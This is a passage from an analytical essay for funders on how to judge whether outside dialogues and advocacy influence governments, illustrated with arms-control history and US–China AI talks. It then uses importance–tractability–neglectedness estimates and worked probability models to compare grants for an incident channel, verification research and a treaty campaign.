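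### How to trace influence

Political scientists often use process tracing to judge whether an outsider influenced a negotiation, since nobody can rerun the negotiation without the outsider. They list each step from the outsider's effort to the result, work out what evidence each step would have left, and look for it. Then they do the same for rival explanations.

Suppose our working group of American and Chinese engineers drafts a threshold for the incident channel, and the two governments later publish one. If the group influenced them, someone in government must have seen its ideas before officials settled the text. Checking whether this happened is called a hoop test. Failing the test rules out the claim that the group had influence, but passing doesn't prove it, because officials ignore many of the drafts they receive.

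A smoking-gun test works the other way round. If the official text required notice of any incident affecting more than 340 servers, and that odd number had appeared only in the group's draft, we could be fairly sure that officials had taken it from the draft. If the number were missing, we would learn much less, since officials often take an idea and reword it.

Witnesses' accounts also need some discounting, because people who ran a dialogue tend to remember it as decisive and officials tend to remember the ideas as their own. The most useful account comes from an official who credits an outsider and gains nothing by doing so.

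### Pugwash and nuclear arms control

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss nuclear weapons. Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist from the area, paid for the meeting. The Pugwash conferences became regular, and in 1995 they shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, one of their founders. Admirers credit them with helping to bring about the 1963 test ban and the 1972 limits on missile defence.

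In September 1962, during negotiations over a nuclear test ban, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting in London proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations that could detect underground tests and reduce the need for inspectors. That December, Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations on Soviet soil. The proposal was specific and the offer followed within months, so the scientists probably influenced the offer. They had much less influence on the treaty, which didn't cover underground tests and therefore needed no stations.

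The influence on missile defence was slower and is harder to isolate. At a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, two Americans, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, argued that defences against missiles would lead each side to build more missiles. Soviet participants found the idea strange, and so did their government. Premier Kosygin rejected it in 1967 when President Johnson's defence secretary put it to him. A smaller Soviet-American group, organised by the Harvard chemist Paul Doty, kept discussing it, and by 1972 the Soviet government had accepted strict limits on missile defences. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who traced these contacts in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), thinks they mattered a good deal.

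There are good rival explanations. The defences the Soviet Union was building around Moscow worked poorly. In 1969 the US Senate narrowly backed an American system, which gave Soviet leaders a strong reason to bargain. American officials had also been making the scientists' argument through official channels. The scientists plausibly helped Soviet officials see why a limit might suit them, and the American programme made the question urgent.

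Soviet scientists needed their government's approval to attend, which led some Westerners to dismiss the meetings as propaganda. It also meant that what the scientists learned could reach the Kremlin. A funder choosing participants for a dialogue with China faces the same trade-off between participants' independence and their access to government.

### Carnegie and the Nunn-Lugar programme

In autumn 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, with tens of thousands of nuclear weapons spread across several republics. Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin proposed using up to $1 billion of the American defence budget for aid. They withdrew the plan in November because their colleagues feared voters would resent spending on foreigners.

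The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, had been funding research on the problem, including a Harvard study in which Ashton Carter and three colleagues examined how the Soviet collapse could endanger control of the weapons. Carter and William Perry later wrote that David Hamburg, Carnegie's president, brought them and another expert to meet Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar on 19 November. Two days later, Carter briefed a group of senators over breakfast. Within a week of the first meeting, the Senate voted 86 to 8 to allow up to $400 million for securing and destroying Soviet weapons.

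Evidence of outside influence is rarely stronger than this. The people and dates are known, and the proposal narrowed between its failure and its success, from broad aid to a programme about weapons. But Carter and Perry were describing their own achievement. Nunn had also been worried since August, when he visited Moscow after the failed coup against Gorbachev, and he would probably have tried again without Carnegie's help. The foundation plausibly improved the bill and saved some months, which may have been valuable because the Soviet Union dissolved that December.

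Carter and Perry took senior posts at the Pentagon in 1993 and helped to run the programme they had promoted. Their example is also the best argument for placing skilled people in government. The programme helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads. By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all the nuclear weapons on their territory, although security assurances and American diplomacy deserve much of the credit.

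The case was unusually favourable because the decisive consent came from Congress, where one respected senator from each party already wanted to act, and because the former Soviet republics were being offered money. A funder should also ask how many similar studies Carnegie paid for that no senator read, because the return on the whole programme depends on those too.

### The landmine ban

Six organisations launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, with Jody Williams as coordinator. By 1997 it had grown to more than 1,000 groups in about 60 countries. That December, 122 governments signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and Williams and the campaign shared the Nobel Peace Prize.

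The timing supports the campaign's claim that it made a difference. Mines had been maiming civilians for decades, and when governments revised the existing rules in May 1996, they agreed only to modest restrictions. Campaigners also attended the negotiations on the ban. But sympathetic governments contributed a lot too. Belgium had already banned mines in 1995. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited other countries to negotiate a ban and return to Ottawa the next year to sign it. He avoided the usual disarmament forum, where any one country could have blocked the treaty. Mines also had limited military value for many of the countries that gave them up.

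The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join the landmine ban. It still did some good, because every minefield a member doesn't lay spares the people who live nearby. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 3,500 in 2013. Clearance work and the end of several wars contributed to that fall, and casualties have since risen again. Russia has laid mines across much of Ukraine, and by early 2026 five of its neighbours had left the treaty.

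This success is a weak model for a ban on superintelligence, though campaigners sometimes hope to repeat it by starting with willing countries and shaming the rest. An agreement without the United States or China would leave most of the danger in place. The approach suits DNA screening better, provided the countries with the large suppliers are willing to join.

### Unofficial talks on AI

Xiao advised people worried about existential risk to encourage cooperation between scientists, companies and other private bodies, which are less constrained by national interests than governments are. *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks* gave the early talks between Brookings and former Chinese officials as an example. Such talks are now common, and we can check claims that two series of them had influence.

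The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. The Safe AI Forum, which began as a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, hosts them, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) reports that participants in the first dialogue, held near Oxford in 2023, called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Later dialogues were held in Beijing and Venice in 2024. The Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton took part in another in Shanghai in July 2025, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

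The most promising sign of possible influence on governments comes from the Beijing meeting in March 2024. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, the scientists ruled out AI that replicates or upgrades itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". That May, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union endorsed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which recognises that severe risks could come from systems that replicate and adapt "without explicit human approval or permission".

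The resemblance suggests influence, and the dates are consistent with it. But researchers who test AI systems had been discussing "autonomous replication and adaptation", the phrase in the ministers' text, since 2023, so the drafters could have taken the idea from them. The head of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, also called for international red lines at the summit. Drafts showing when the words about human approval entered the statement, or testimony from someone who wrote it, would settle whether there was influence.

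Even if the wording did come from Beijing, the ministers' version was much weaker, describing a risk where the scientists had proposed a prohibition. China did not endorse the ministers' statement. The ministers hoped to develop proposals on risk thresholds before the next summit, in Paris, but that summit ended without agreed thresholds. The proposal to spend a third of research budgets on safety does not appear in the Seoul text.

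Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes a proposal from Venice that went further, requiring developers to show their own governments that their systems would not cross the red lines. This would be easier to trace than a general warning, because anyone can check whether a law requires such a demonstration.

Some claims of influence are broader. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua University professor, says many governments, including China's, have used IDAIS statements as references for policy. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reports that statements from track II talks have informed official negotiations. Both claims may be true, but a funder would need to know which rule or clause changed to act on them.

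### Credit for what governments already wanted

The other series, a dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University on AI and national security, began in October 2019. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded it, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). It had held 11 rounds by January 2025. In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the head of the American delegation, Colin Kahl, said the participants had found common ground on keeping humans in control of nuclear launches. He was proud that Presidents Biden and Xi had endorsed the same principle in November 2024. Andrew Forrest, Minderoo's founder, traced the progress to a glossary of AI terms that the two teams published in August 2024.

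The United States needed no persuading, because it had long held that AI should not replace human judgement in decisions on nuclear weapons (Digital Watch, *Biden and Xi reach agreement to restrict AI in nuclear weapons decisions*). A year before the leaders' statement, Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Beijing was showing signs of being receptive. The dialogue was four years old by then and may have helped make Beijing receptive, but the glossary can't have, because the teams published it nine months later.

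This partly supports Shanahan's claim, mentioned earlier, that quiet talks made the leaders' understanding possible, but it is far from showing that the talks alone did. The best evidence would be a Chinese official's account of whose arguments changed minds in Beijing, which may never become public. Edelman says in Brookings that track II talks are useful because governments can deny any connection with the outcome. Participants protect that deniability. For example, two people involved in a 2024 meeting in Thailand asked DefenseScoop (2024) not to publish until the meeting was over. A funder can reasonably ask for a confidential record of which officials the participants briefed, when, and what those officials did next.

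Another mistake is to count meetings or papers as results. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the Brookings talks helped lay the groundwork for the official meeting in Geneva in May 2024. Ryan Hass, who has taken part in the talks from the American side, calls the Geneva meeting "shambolic" in a Brookings publication because the two governments arrived with different expectations. If both accounts are right, years of dialogue contributed to an official meeting that was badly prepared.

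Similarly, the glossary would be a result if negotiators used its definitions, but in September 2026 the two governments couldn't agree in their published texts on whether to call the subject AI or "super intelligence". Writing for Brookings, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who was there from the start, more modestly credits the dialogue with building understanding and trust among the experts, but says tensions between the two countries limited its progress.

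### More research or more advocates

Funders also disagree about what to fund. If Muehlhauser was right that nobody knew which goals were good, funders should pay for research before campaigning. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, argued the opposite in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a 2025 series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thinks that roughly a dozen good ideas are going unused because hardly anyone is promoting them.

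Green-Lowe counted the full-time equivalent of about 200 researchers and 56 advocates working on AI governance in the United States, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He thinks the ratio should be reversed. Most governance research affects policy only by making advocates more effective, so another researcher adds little when there are few advocates to help. Legislators are also busy, and in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* he guesses that an average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. The incidents of 2026 have probably made that guess too low, but a short, finished bill still has an advantage over a long paper.

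He had a stake in the argument, because the main funders of AI safety had turned his organisation down. Open Philanthropy praised its policy ideas but doubted that its lobbying had achieved enough. His stake doesn't make him wrong, and the researchers who advise funders have their own stake in research.

The ratio is weak evidence on its own. One reader replied that there should be many more proposals than finished bills, because a few policies probably account for most of the benefit and some that look promising will turn out to be harmful. Green-Lowe's list of eleven neglected policies gives this reply some support. He recommends visas for foreign AI researchers, partly to widen the American lead over China, but the models of AI races don't settle whether a wider lead makes anyone safer.

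But the two sides disagree less than it seems. At least four of Green-Lowe's policies resemble ideas that Muehlhauser tentatively endorsed in 2023: tracking advanced chips, clearer liability, an antitrust exemption and public money for safety research. Green-Lowe says that most of the eleven policies had no drafted text. For example, nobody had written the antitrust waiver or worked out how much insurance an AI developer should carry. He advises researchers to do this work themselves, so part of his complaint is about the kind of research that funders pay for.

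Several kinds of evidence would help to decide the dispute:

- Independent specialists could rate the neglected policies without knowing who proposed them. If they disagreed about whether most of the policies would help or harm, that would favour more research.
- Researchers could trace why past proposals failed. A proposal that officials read and rejected on its merits needed better work, while one that never reached them needed an advocate.
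- Advocates could visit a random selection of legislative offices, and researchers could compare the bills and hearing questions that came out of those offices with the rest. Political scientists have run experiments of this kind in American state legislatures, with mixed results.

Funders need to write down in advance what they expect each grant to change. Green-Lowe complains that the funders who rejected him gave him no scores or targets. One grantmaker told him that targets invite abuse, because a group judged by how many meetings it holds with Congress can arrange hundreds of useless ones. That is a good reason not to count meetings, but a funder could still record a forecast, such as a 20% chance that a named committee adopts a particular clause within two years, and check it later.

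One item on Green-Lowe's list, an international hotline for AI incidents, has already had a partial test. In 2025 he said that, as far as he knew, nobody had a detailed plan for one, including who would staff it, which incidents it would cover and what the operators could do. In September 2026, after a frightening model and a serious break-in had alarmed officials, the United States proposed an incident notification system to China, as The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports. The idea seems to have spread without the many advocates he thought such ideas needed. But Bessent didn't explain how the system would work when he announced the proposal, and most of Green-Lowe's questions were still open. A funder who had paid for a detailed plan in 2025 could have offered it to both governments that week.

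## Estimating tractability with numbers

A funder in 2025 could also have spent that money on verification research or on a campaign to ban superintelligence. To choose among these options, the funder has to combine the judgements from the earlier steps. Many funders do this with a formula whose three terms are importance, tractability and neglectedness.

### The formula

According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the approach around 2013 at the organisation that became Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, gave the terms exact definitions in late 2014:

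- Importance is the good done for each 1% of the problem that somebody solves.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved for each 1% increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases resources.

When we multiply the three, "percentage solved" and "percentage increase in resources" each appear once above and once below the line, so they cancel:

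(good done ÷ % solved) × (% solved ÷ % increase) × (% increase ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

Suppose solving a problem completely would do 1,000 units of good, or 10 units for each 1% solved. Doubling resources would solve 5% of the problem, so each 1% increase in resources solves 0.05%. The field spends $50 million a year, so an extra $1 million is a 2% increase and does 10 × 0.05 × 2 = 1 unit of good. If the field already spent $5 billion, the same million would be a 0.02% increase and would do a hundredth as much good.

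The formula is true by definition, so all the uncertainty is in the inputs.

### Logarithmic returns

The formula is most convenient when returns are roughly logarithmic, meaning each doubling of resources solves about the same share of the problem. Going from $1 million to $2 million achieves about as much as going from $10 million to $20 million.

Thomas Kwa argues that under this assumption most problems have fairly similar tractability. His baseline is a problem that is 10% solved by one doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to become 10% solved. Kwa thinks humanity could make that much progress with fewer resources on most problems it can solve at all, including starting a colony on Mars. One doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but such problems are rare.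 Most problems that people bother to analyse should therefore be within a factor of 100 of one another in tractability.

If Kwa is right, anyone who thinks cooperation is thousands of times less tractable than technical safety research needs a special reason. He allows for some, such as problems that may be impossible to solve and problems that nobody knows how to attack. A treaty halting superintelligence could be both kinds of problem. A thousand times the money would pay for more lobbyists and advertisements, but the decision belongs mainly to two governments, and perhaps no campaign, however large, would persuade them.

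Unlike many problems, a treaty also succeeds or fails as a whole. The nuclear test ban treaty got 72% of the Senate votes it needed, but the United States did not ratify it. For a single treaty, "percentage solved" therefore has to mean the chance of success.

Logarithmic returns are easier to believe for a whole field than for a single problem. Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* considers areas that contain many separate problems, such as lobbying for a range of related policy changes. Some changes will be easy and others hard, so a funder can watch progress slow as the easy ones run out. A funder who backs one treaty may see no result for twenty years and still not know whether success was close.

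### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Cotton-Barratt models such cases in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. A problem has a difficulty *D*, which is the amount of resources needed to solve it completely. Spending less than *D* achieves nothing. The model is meant for cases where we don't know *D* even to the nearest factor of ten, so we would give at most about a 30% chance that it lies between any particular amount and ten times that amount. One suggested example is political lobbying for a large change.

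The simplest way to describe this ignorance is to treat every factor of ten as equally likely between a lowest plausible cost *x* and a highest plausible cost *y*. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches *z* is then:

ln(*z*/*x*) ÷ ln(*y*/*x*)

Suppose a treaty would cost between $1 million and $100 billion to bring about, and each of the five factors of ten in that range has a 20% chance of containing the true cost. If the world has already spent $100 million without success, that rules out two of them and leaves three. Doubling that spending would cover 0.301 of a factor of ten (the base-10 logarithm of 2), so it would have a 0.301/3, or about 10%, chance of success. Most of this chance comes early in the doubling, and the next $1 million alone has about a 0.14% chance of success.

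Oddly, failure has raised the estimated chance that the next doubling of spending will succeed. Before any spending, the chance of success between $100 million and $200 million was 0.301/5, or 6%. It rose because the model assumes that $100 billion would certainly be enough, and less of the range is now left to search. Anyone who doubts that the goal is possible should also become more doubtful with each failure. Someone who initially thought there was a 29% chance that the treaty was attainable would put it at 20% after the first $100 million failed. In a comment on the original article, Cotton-Barratt recommends correcting for this by multiplying the result by the current chance that the goal is possible at all.

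The estimate depends only weakly on the highest plausible cost. Raising that cost a hundredfold, to $10 trillion, lowers the next doubling's chance of success from 10% to 6%.

The model works badly when part of a project takes a known minimum time. If a treaty depends on meters that take engineers at least five years to develop and install, no amount of lobbying this year can complete it.

People often replace all this with a single guess about difficulty. Someone who thinks the treaty will cost $150 million may conclude that the next $50 million will secure it. In the example above, the next $50 million has only about a 6% chance of doing so, even if the treaty is attainable. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) warns against this mistake. It recommends "moderate fatalism", which means accepting that our effort will probably not make the difference, while recognising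 that a small chance may still justify it.

Cotton-Barratt replied that a single guess can also make people too pessimistic. Someone who is sure that the treaty will cost $1 billion would think that spending the next $50 million achieves nothing. He added that extra work often speeds up a solution that would have come eventually anyway. Opening an incident channel a year early adds about a year of protection. For a treaty that has to be in force before someone builds superintelligence, a year might determine whether the treaty works at all, or it might make no difference.

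### A worked estimate

We can now estimate the value of doubling the money spent on a binding US–China limit on dangerous AI development. All the inputs are illustrative:

1. The world has spent $100 million, and the next $100 million has a 10% chance of success if the limit is attainable.
2. There is a 20% chance that it is attainable.
3. If the two countries adopt the limit, it reduces existential risk by 5% of its current level, for example from 10% to 9.5%.

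The expected reduction is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1% of the risk. But the effort might backfire, given the sign uncertainty described earlier. If there is a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 0.5%, the expected harm is 0.05%, which cancels half of the expected benefit.

The harm looks small next to a possible 5% reduction, but that reduction happens only if the limit is attainable and the money secures it. The harm still matters because a clumsy campaign can make governments more suspicious of each other even if it gets nowhere near a treaty.

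How far a 0.05% relative reduction lowers the probability of catastrophe depends on the size of the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress was rapid, and a 2% chance if it was slow. The $100 million would lower the probability of such a catastrophe by 1 in 20,000 if the risk is 10%, and by 1 in 100,000 if it is 2%. The chance of an existential catastrophe is presumably lower, because most people could survive the disasters in that forecast.

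The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Net reduction in risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05% |
| The limit could cost up to $10 trillion, not $100 billion | 0.01% |
| The chance that it is attainable is 10%, not 20% | 0 |
| It would reduce the risk by 10%, not 5% | 0.15% |
| The chance of backfiring is 2%, not 10% | 0.09% |
| The chance of backfiring is 20%, not 10% | 0 |

Someone could reasonably halve the estimated chance that governments would ever agree, or double the estimated chance of backfiring. Either change would reduce the estimated net benefit of the money to zero.

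### What was wrong with Ohl's scores

Ohl gave international cooperation a score of 14 for importance, 6 for neglectedness and 4 for tractability. He used a version of the formula from the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, in which two points represent a factor of ten, so users add scores instead of multiplying.

Ohl's importance score starts from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 10% from AI and 3.3% from engineered pandemics. Ohl guessed that better cooperation could prevent at least one in twenty of these catastrophes, a reduction in risk of at least about 0.7 percentage points. He supported this with another guess, that earlier commitments to arms control would have prevented roughly a tenth of the Cold War's nuclear near-misses.

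The 0.7 points are what we would gain if governments cooperated. We can use this figure for importance if the tractability score measures how much cooperation extra resources would produce. But Ohl based his tractability score on governments' moderate record of cooperating when the benefits were uncertain. That record concerns how often governments cooperate, and we need to know how much more often they would if advocates had twice the money. Ohl said he did not know what it would cost to reach a strong level of cooperation, which is the main thing the formula requires.

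His answer may still be about right. On the 80,000 Hours scale, a 4 means that doubling the effort would solve about 1% of the problem, and the worked estimate above implies 2% (10% of 20%). The two figures are close partly by luck. He also made no deduction for harm, although he discussed the danger of totalitarian world government.

To score neglectedness, Ohl added up the budgets of eight organisations, which came to about $57 million a year, and doubled the total to allow for related work elsewhere. He sensibly warned that the attention of major governments was a better measure than funding, but this did not affect the score.

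### How the three factors mislead

Ohl's total illustrates the common error of defining a problem broadly when estimating its importance and narrowly when counting the money spent on it. If the benefit is "the United States and China avoid a dangerous AI race", then diplomats, intelligence analysts and company safety teams all contribute to it. Suppose they spend $5 billion a year between them. An extra $1 million is then a 0.02% increase, but measured against Ohl's $114 million it is 0.9%, which makes the problem seem over 40 times more neglected.

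Counting only part of the spending can distort comparisons even when the boundaries match. One year of charitable grants may be a fair way to compare work on malaria vaccines in two countries, but not to compare AI diplomacy with malaria, because much of the work on AI diplomacy happens inside governments and that work grew quickly in 2026.

Kwa's argument can also be misused by redefining the problem. Suppose we redefine "cooperation on AI" as "cooperation on all dangerous technologies that anyone will ever invent", which makes the problem 1,000 times more important. If we assume that tractability can't have fallen by more than a factor of 100, we'll conclude that the case for a grant is at least ten times stronger, even though the grant still pays the same people to do the same work. Ohl came close to this error when he wrote that the benefits for undiscovered risks might dwarf those for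 known ones, but he sensibly left them out of his scores.

A method may be able to remove only part of a risk. Even with unlimited funding, US–China diplomacy would not solve the technical problem of controlling a superintelligence or stop a third country from building one. If diplomacy could remove at most a fifth of the risk, we should count only that fifth when we estimate importance.

Multiplying average estimates can also mislead when the factors are correlated. finm imagines a box that is equally likely to contain either of two puzzles. One pays $1,000 but is nearly impossible, and the other pays $1 and is trivial. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of solving the puzzle is about half, so multiplying the averages suggests that trying is worth $250. It is actually worth less than $1, because the valuable puzzle is the one we almost certainly can't solve.

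International agreements are often like these puzzles, because the deep ones are hard to get and the shallow ones change little. Multiplying the average value of "an AI agreement" by the average chance of getting one will therefore overestimate the expected value, perhaps by a lot. Estimating each agreement separately avoids this error.

### What forecasters expect

We can check some of these inputs against published forecasts, as long as we read the questions closely. Metaculus, a website where the public makes and updates forecasts, has a question on whether the United States and China will reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029. Two other Metaculus questions are about a treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) covers joining one, and *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors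 AI development* covers signing one. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* has later figures for both. The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) about restrictions by individual governments.

| Event | Date of forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| US and China agree to limit frontier AI development | June 2026 | 9% before 2029 |
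| Both are party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | July 2025 | 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035, 40% by 2040 |
| The same | October 2025 | 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 |
| Both have signed such a treaty | January 2025 | 35% by 2030, 59% by 2035, 71% by 2040 |
| The same | October 2025 | 26% by 2030, 40% by 2035, 50% by 2040 |
| The US, UK or EU restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds | May–June 2026 | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030, 75% by 2034 |

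In October 2025, forecasters thought a signed treaty considerably more likely than one that both countries had joined. The gap makes sense because countries can sign a treaty without ratifying it, as happened with the test ban. A treaty that only monitored AI would count, so the forecasts overstate the chance of a treaty that halts anything. Only about two dozen people had answered each treaty question, and all the forecasts predate the incidents of July 2026 and the September agreement.

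Experts thought a national restriction much more likely than an international one, but whether a national restriction counts depends on how the question is worded. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this ban because Anthropic had already released the models.

Other surveys produce numbers that can be mistaken for probabilities. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal asked mostly American foreign policy specialists how coherent AI governance would be in 2035. The median answer was 29 out of 100, which is the degree of coherence they expected, not a 29% chance of a treaty. A plurality thought a US–China agreement was the most likely route to a binding agreement among many countries.

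The 9% forecast fits the worked estimate fairly well. If total spending rose from $100 million to $1 billion by 2029, it would cover one of the three remaining factors of ten, and the chance of a binding limit would be a third of 20%, or about 7%. The match is weak evidence, since the Metaculus question is not restricted to binding agreements, but a forecast of 0.1% or 60% would have been a reason to recheck the inputs.

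Forecasts of this kind do not measure tractability. The chance of an agreement could be 9% whether a grant would raise it by 1 percentage point or not at all.

### Three grants compared

Suppose a donor has $5 million and three proposals. The first would fund technical support for the US–China incident channel. Engineers would draft a threshold and reporting formats for the regular updates and urgent contact that MacCarthy and Schonander recommend. The second would pay researchers to build verification devices and try to cheat them. The third would fund a campaign for a treaty halting superintelligence, like the one drafted by Scher and colleagues.

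The table gives a central guess for each input, with a range in brackets. The last three rows are in millionths of the existential risk from AI, so a result of 100 means the grant lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. All the inputs are illustrative.

| | Incident channel | Verification research | Treaty campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Both governments adopt a workable threshold | Methods that work are ready by 2030 | The treaty takes effect and holds |
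| Chance without the grant | 60% | 25% | 2% |
| Percentage points the grant adds | 5 (1 to 10) | 2 (0.5 to 5) | 0.035 (0.007 to 0.42) |
| Chance that governments then use the result | Already counted | 10% (2% to 20%) | Already counted |
| Cut in risk if they do | 0.1% (0.02% to 0.3%) | 5% (1% to 10%) | 20% (5% to 40%) |
| Expected benefit | 50 | 100 | 70 |
| Expected harm | 10 (0 to 50) | 10 (0 to 50) | 50 (0 to 500) |
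| Net benefit | 40 (−50 to 300) | 90 (−50 to 1,000) | 20 (−500 to 1,700) |

The campaign's 0.035 percentage points come from the model of unknown difficulty. If the world has spent $100 million and the treaty could cost up to $100 billion, another $5 million covers 0.7% of the remaining range on a logarithmic scale. The central guess is a 5% chance that such a treaty is attainable at all, and 5% of 0.7% is 0.035%.

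The incident channel is by far the most likely of the three to succeed, but it doesn't rank first, because it will probably happen anyway and would not reduce the risk much. If both governments had already assigned technical staff, its chance of success without the grant might be 90%, and the grant might add only 1 percentage point. The expected benefit would then fall to 10, and the expected harm would cancel it out.

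Verification research ranks first under the central guesses, but its net benefit depends heavily on the chance that governments would use the results. If that chance were 2%, the net benefit would fall from 90 to 10, and the channel would rank first instead.

The campaign could overtake verification research if persuading governments is cheaper than the table assumes. If the treaty would cost at most $1 billion, the campaign's net benefit would rise to about 160. The campaign also has the most optimistic result in the table, because the treaty would reduce the risk so much. But it has the worst result too, so a donor who is unsure whether a public campaign would harden opposition should look into that before giving.

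Optimism about political will raises the estimates for both the campaign and verification research. Doubling the chance that the treaty is attainable, to 10%, raises the campaign's net benefit to about 90, which matches the original estimate for verification research. But if governments were twice as willing to accept a treaty, they would presumably also be about twice as likely to use verification methods, and the net benefit of that research would rise to 190. Someone who prefers the campaign therefore needs a reason to think that money can change governments' minds, as well as hope that their minds will change.

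The table doesn't show whether any of the three is better than technical safety research. To find out, the donor would have to make the same kind of estimate for $5 million spent on that research, including the chance that it backfires.

### Are the numbers too soft to use?

Critics object that nobody can tell a 5% chance of a treaty from a 1% chance, so calculations like these only make the author's existing beliefs look scientific. Errors also multiply. Someone who is too optimistic by a factor of three on each of four inputs will be wrong by a factor of 81, and a person who likes a proposal will probably err in the same direction every time.

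Survey evidence suggests that people handle small probabilities badly. In a survey published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 750,000 times lower when they answered in the form "1 in X".

The objection is right about the ranking. Net benefits of 90, 40 and 20 mean very little when the ranges run from below zero to several hundred or more, so a donor who chose verification research because 90 is greater than 40 would be misusing the table. Estimates that rely on very small chances of enormous benefits are especially suspect, because an arbitrary input can make almost any project look worthwhile.

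But a donor with $5 million still has to decide how to use it, and giving it to a campaign without calculating anything assumes that the campaign's chance of success is high enough. Writing the numbers down lets other people see and challenge that assumption. In the table, the campaign does more good than harm only if the chance that the treaty is attainable is above about 3.5%. Two people who disagree about the campaign can now find out whether they disagree about that chance, the cost of persuading governments or the danger of a backlash. Arguing only about whether cooperation is "tractable" can hide which of these they disagree about.

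A donor can also improve some of the inputs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes a partnership in which professional forecasters from Metaculus estimate the chances of possible confidence-building measures between nuclear rivals, starting with the United States and China. A donor could ask such forecasters how likely both governments are to publish a notification threshold by the end of 2027 if the engineers get their grant, and how likely they are to do so if the engineers don't. The donor needs the difference between these two probabilities. If the forecasters can't agree whether there is a difference, the donor should probably start with a smaller grant.
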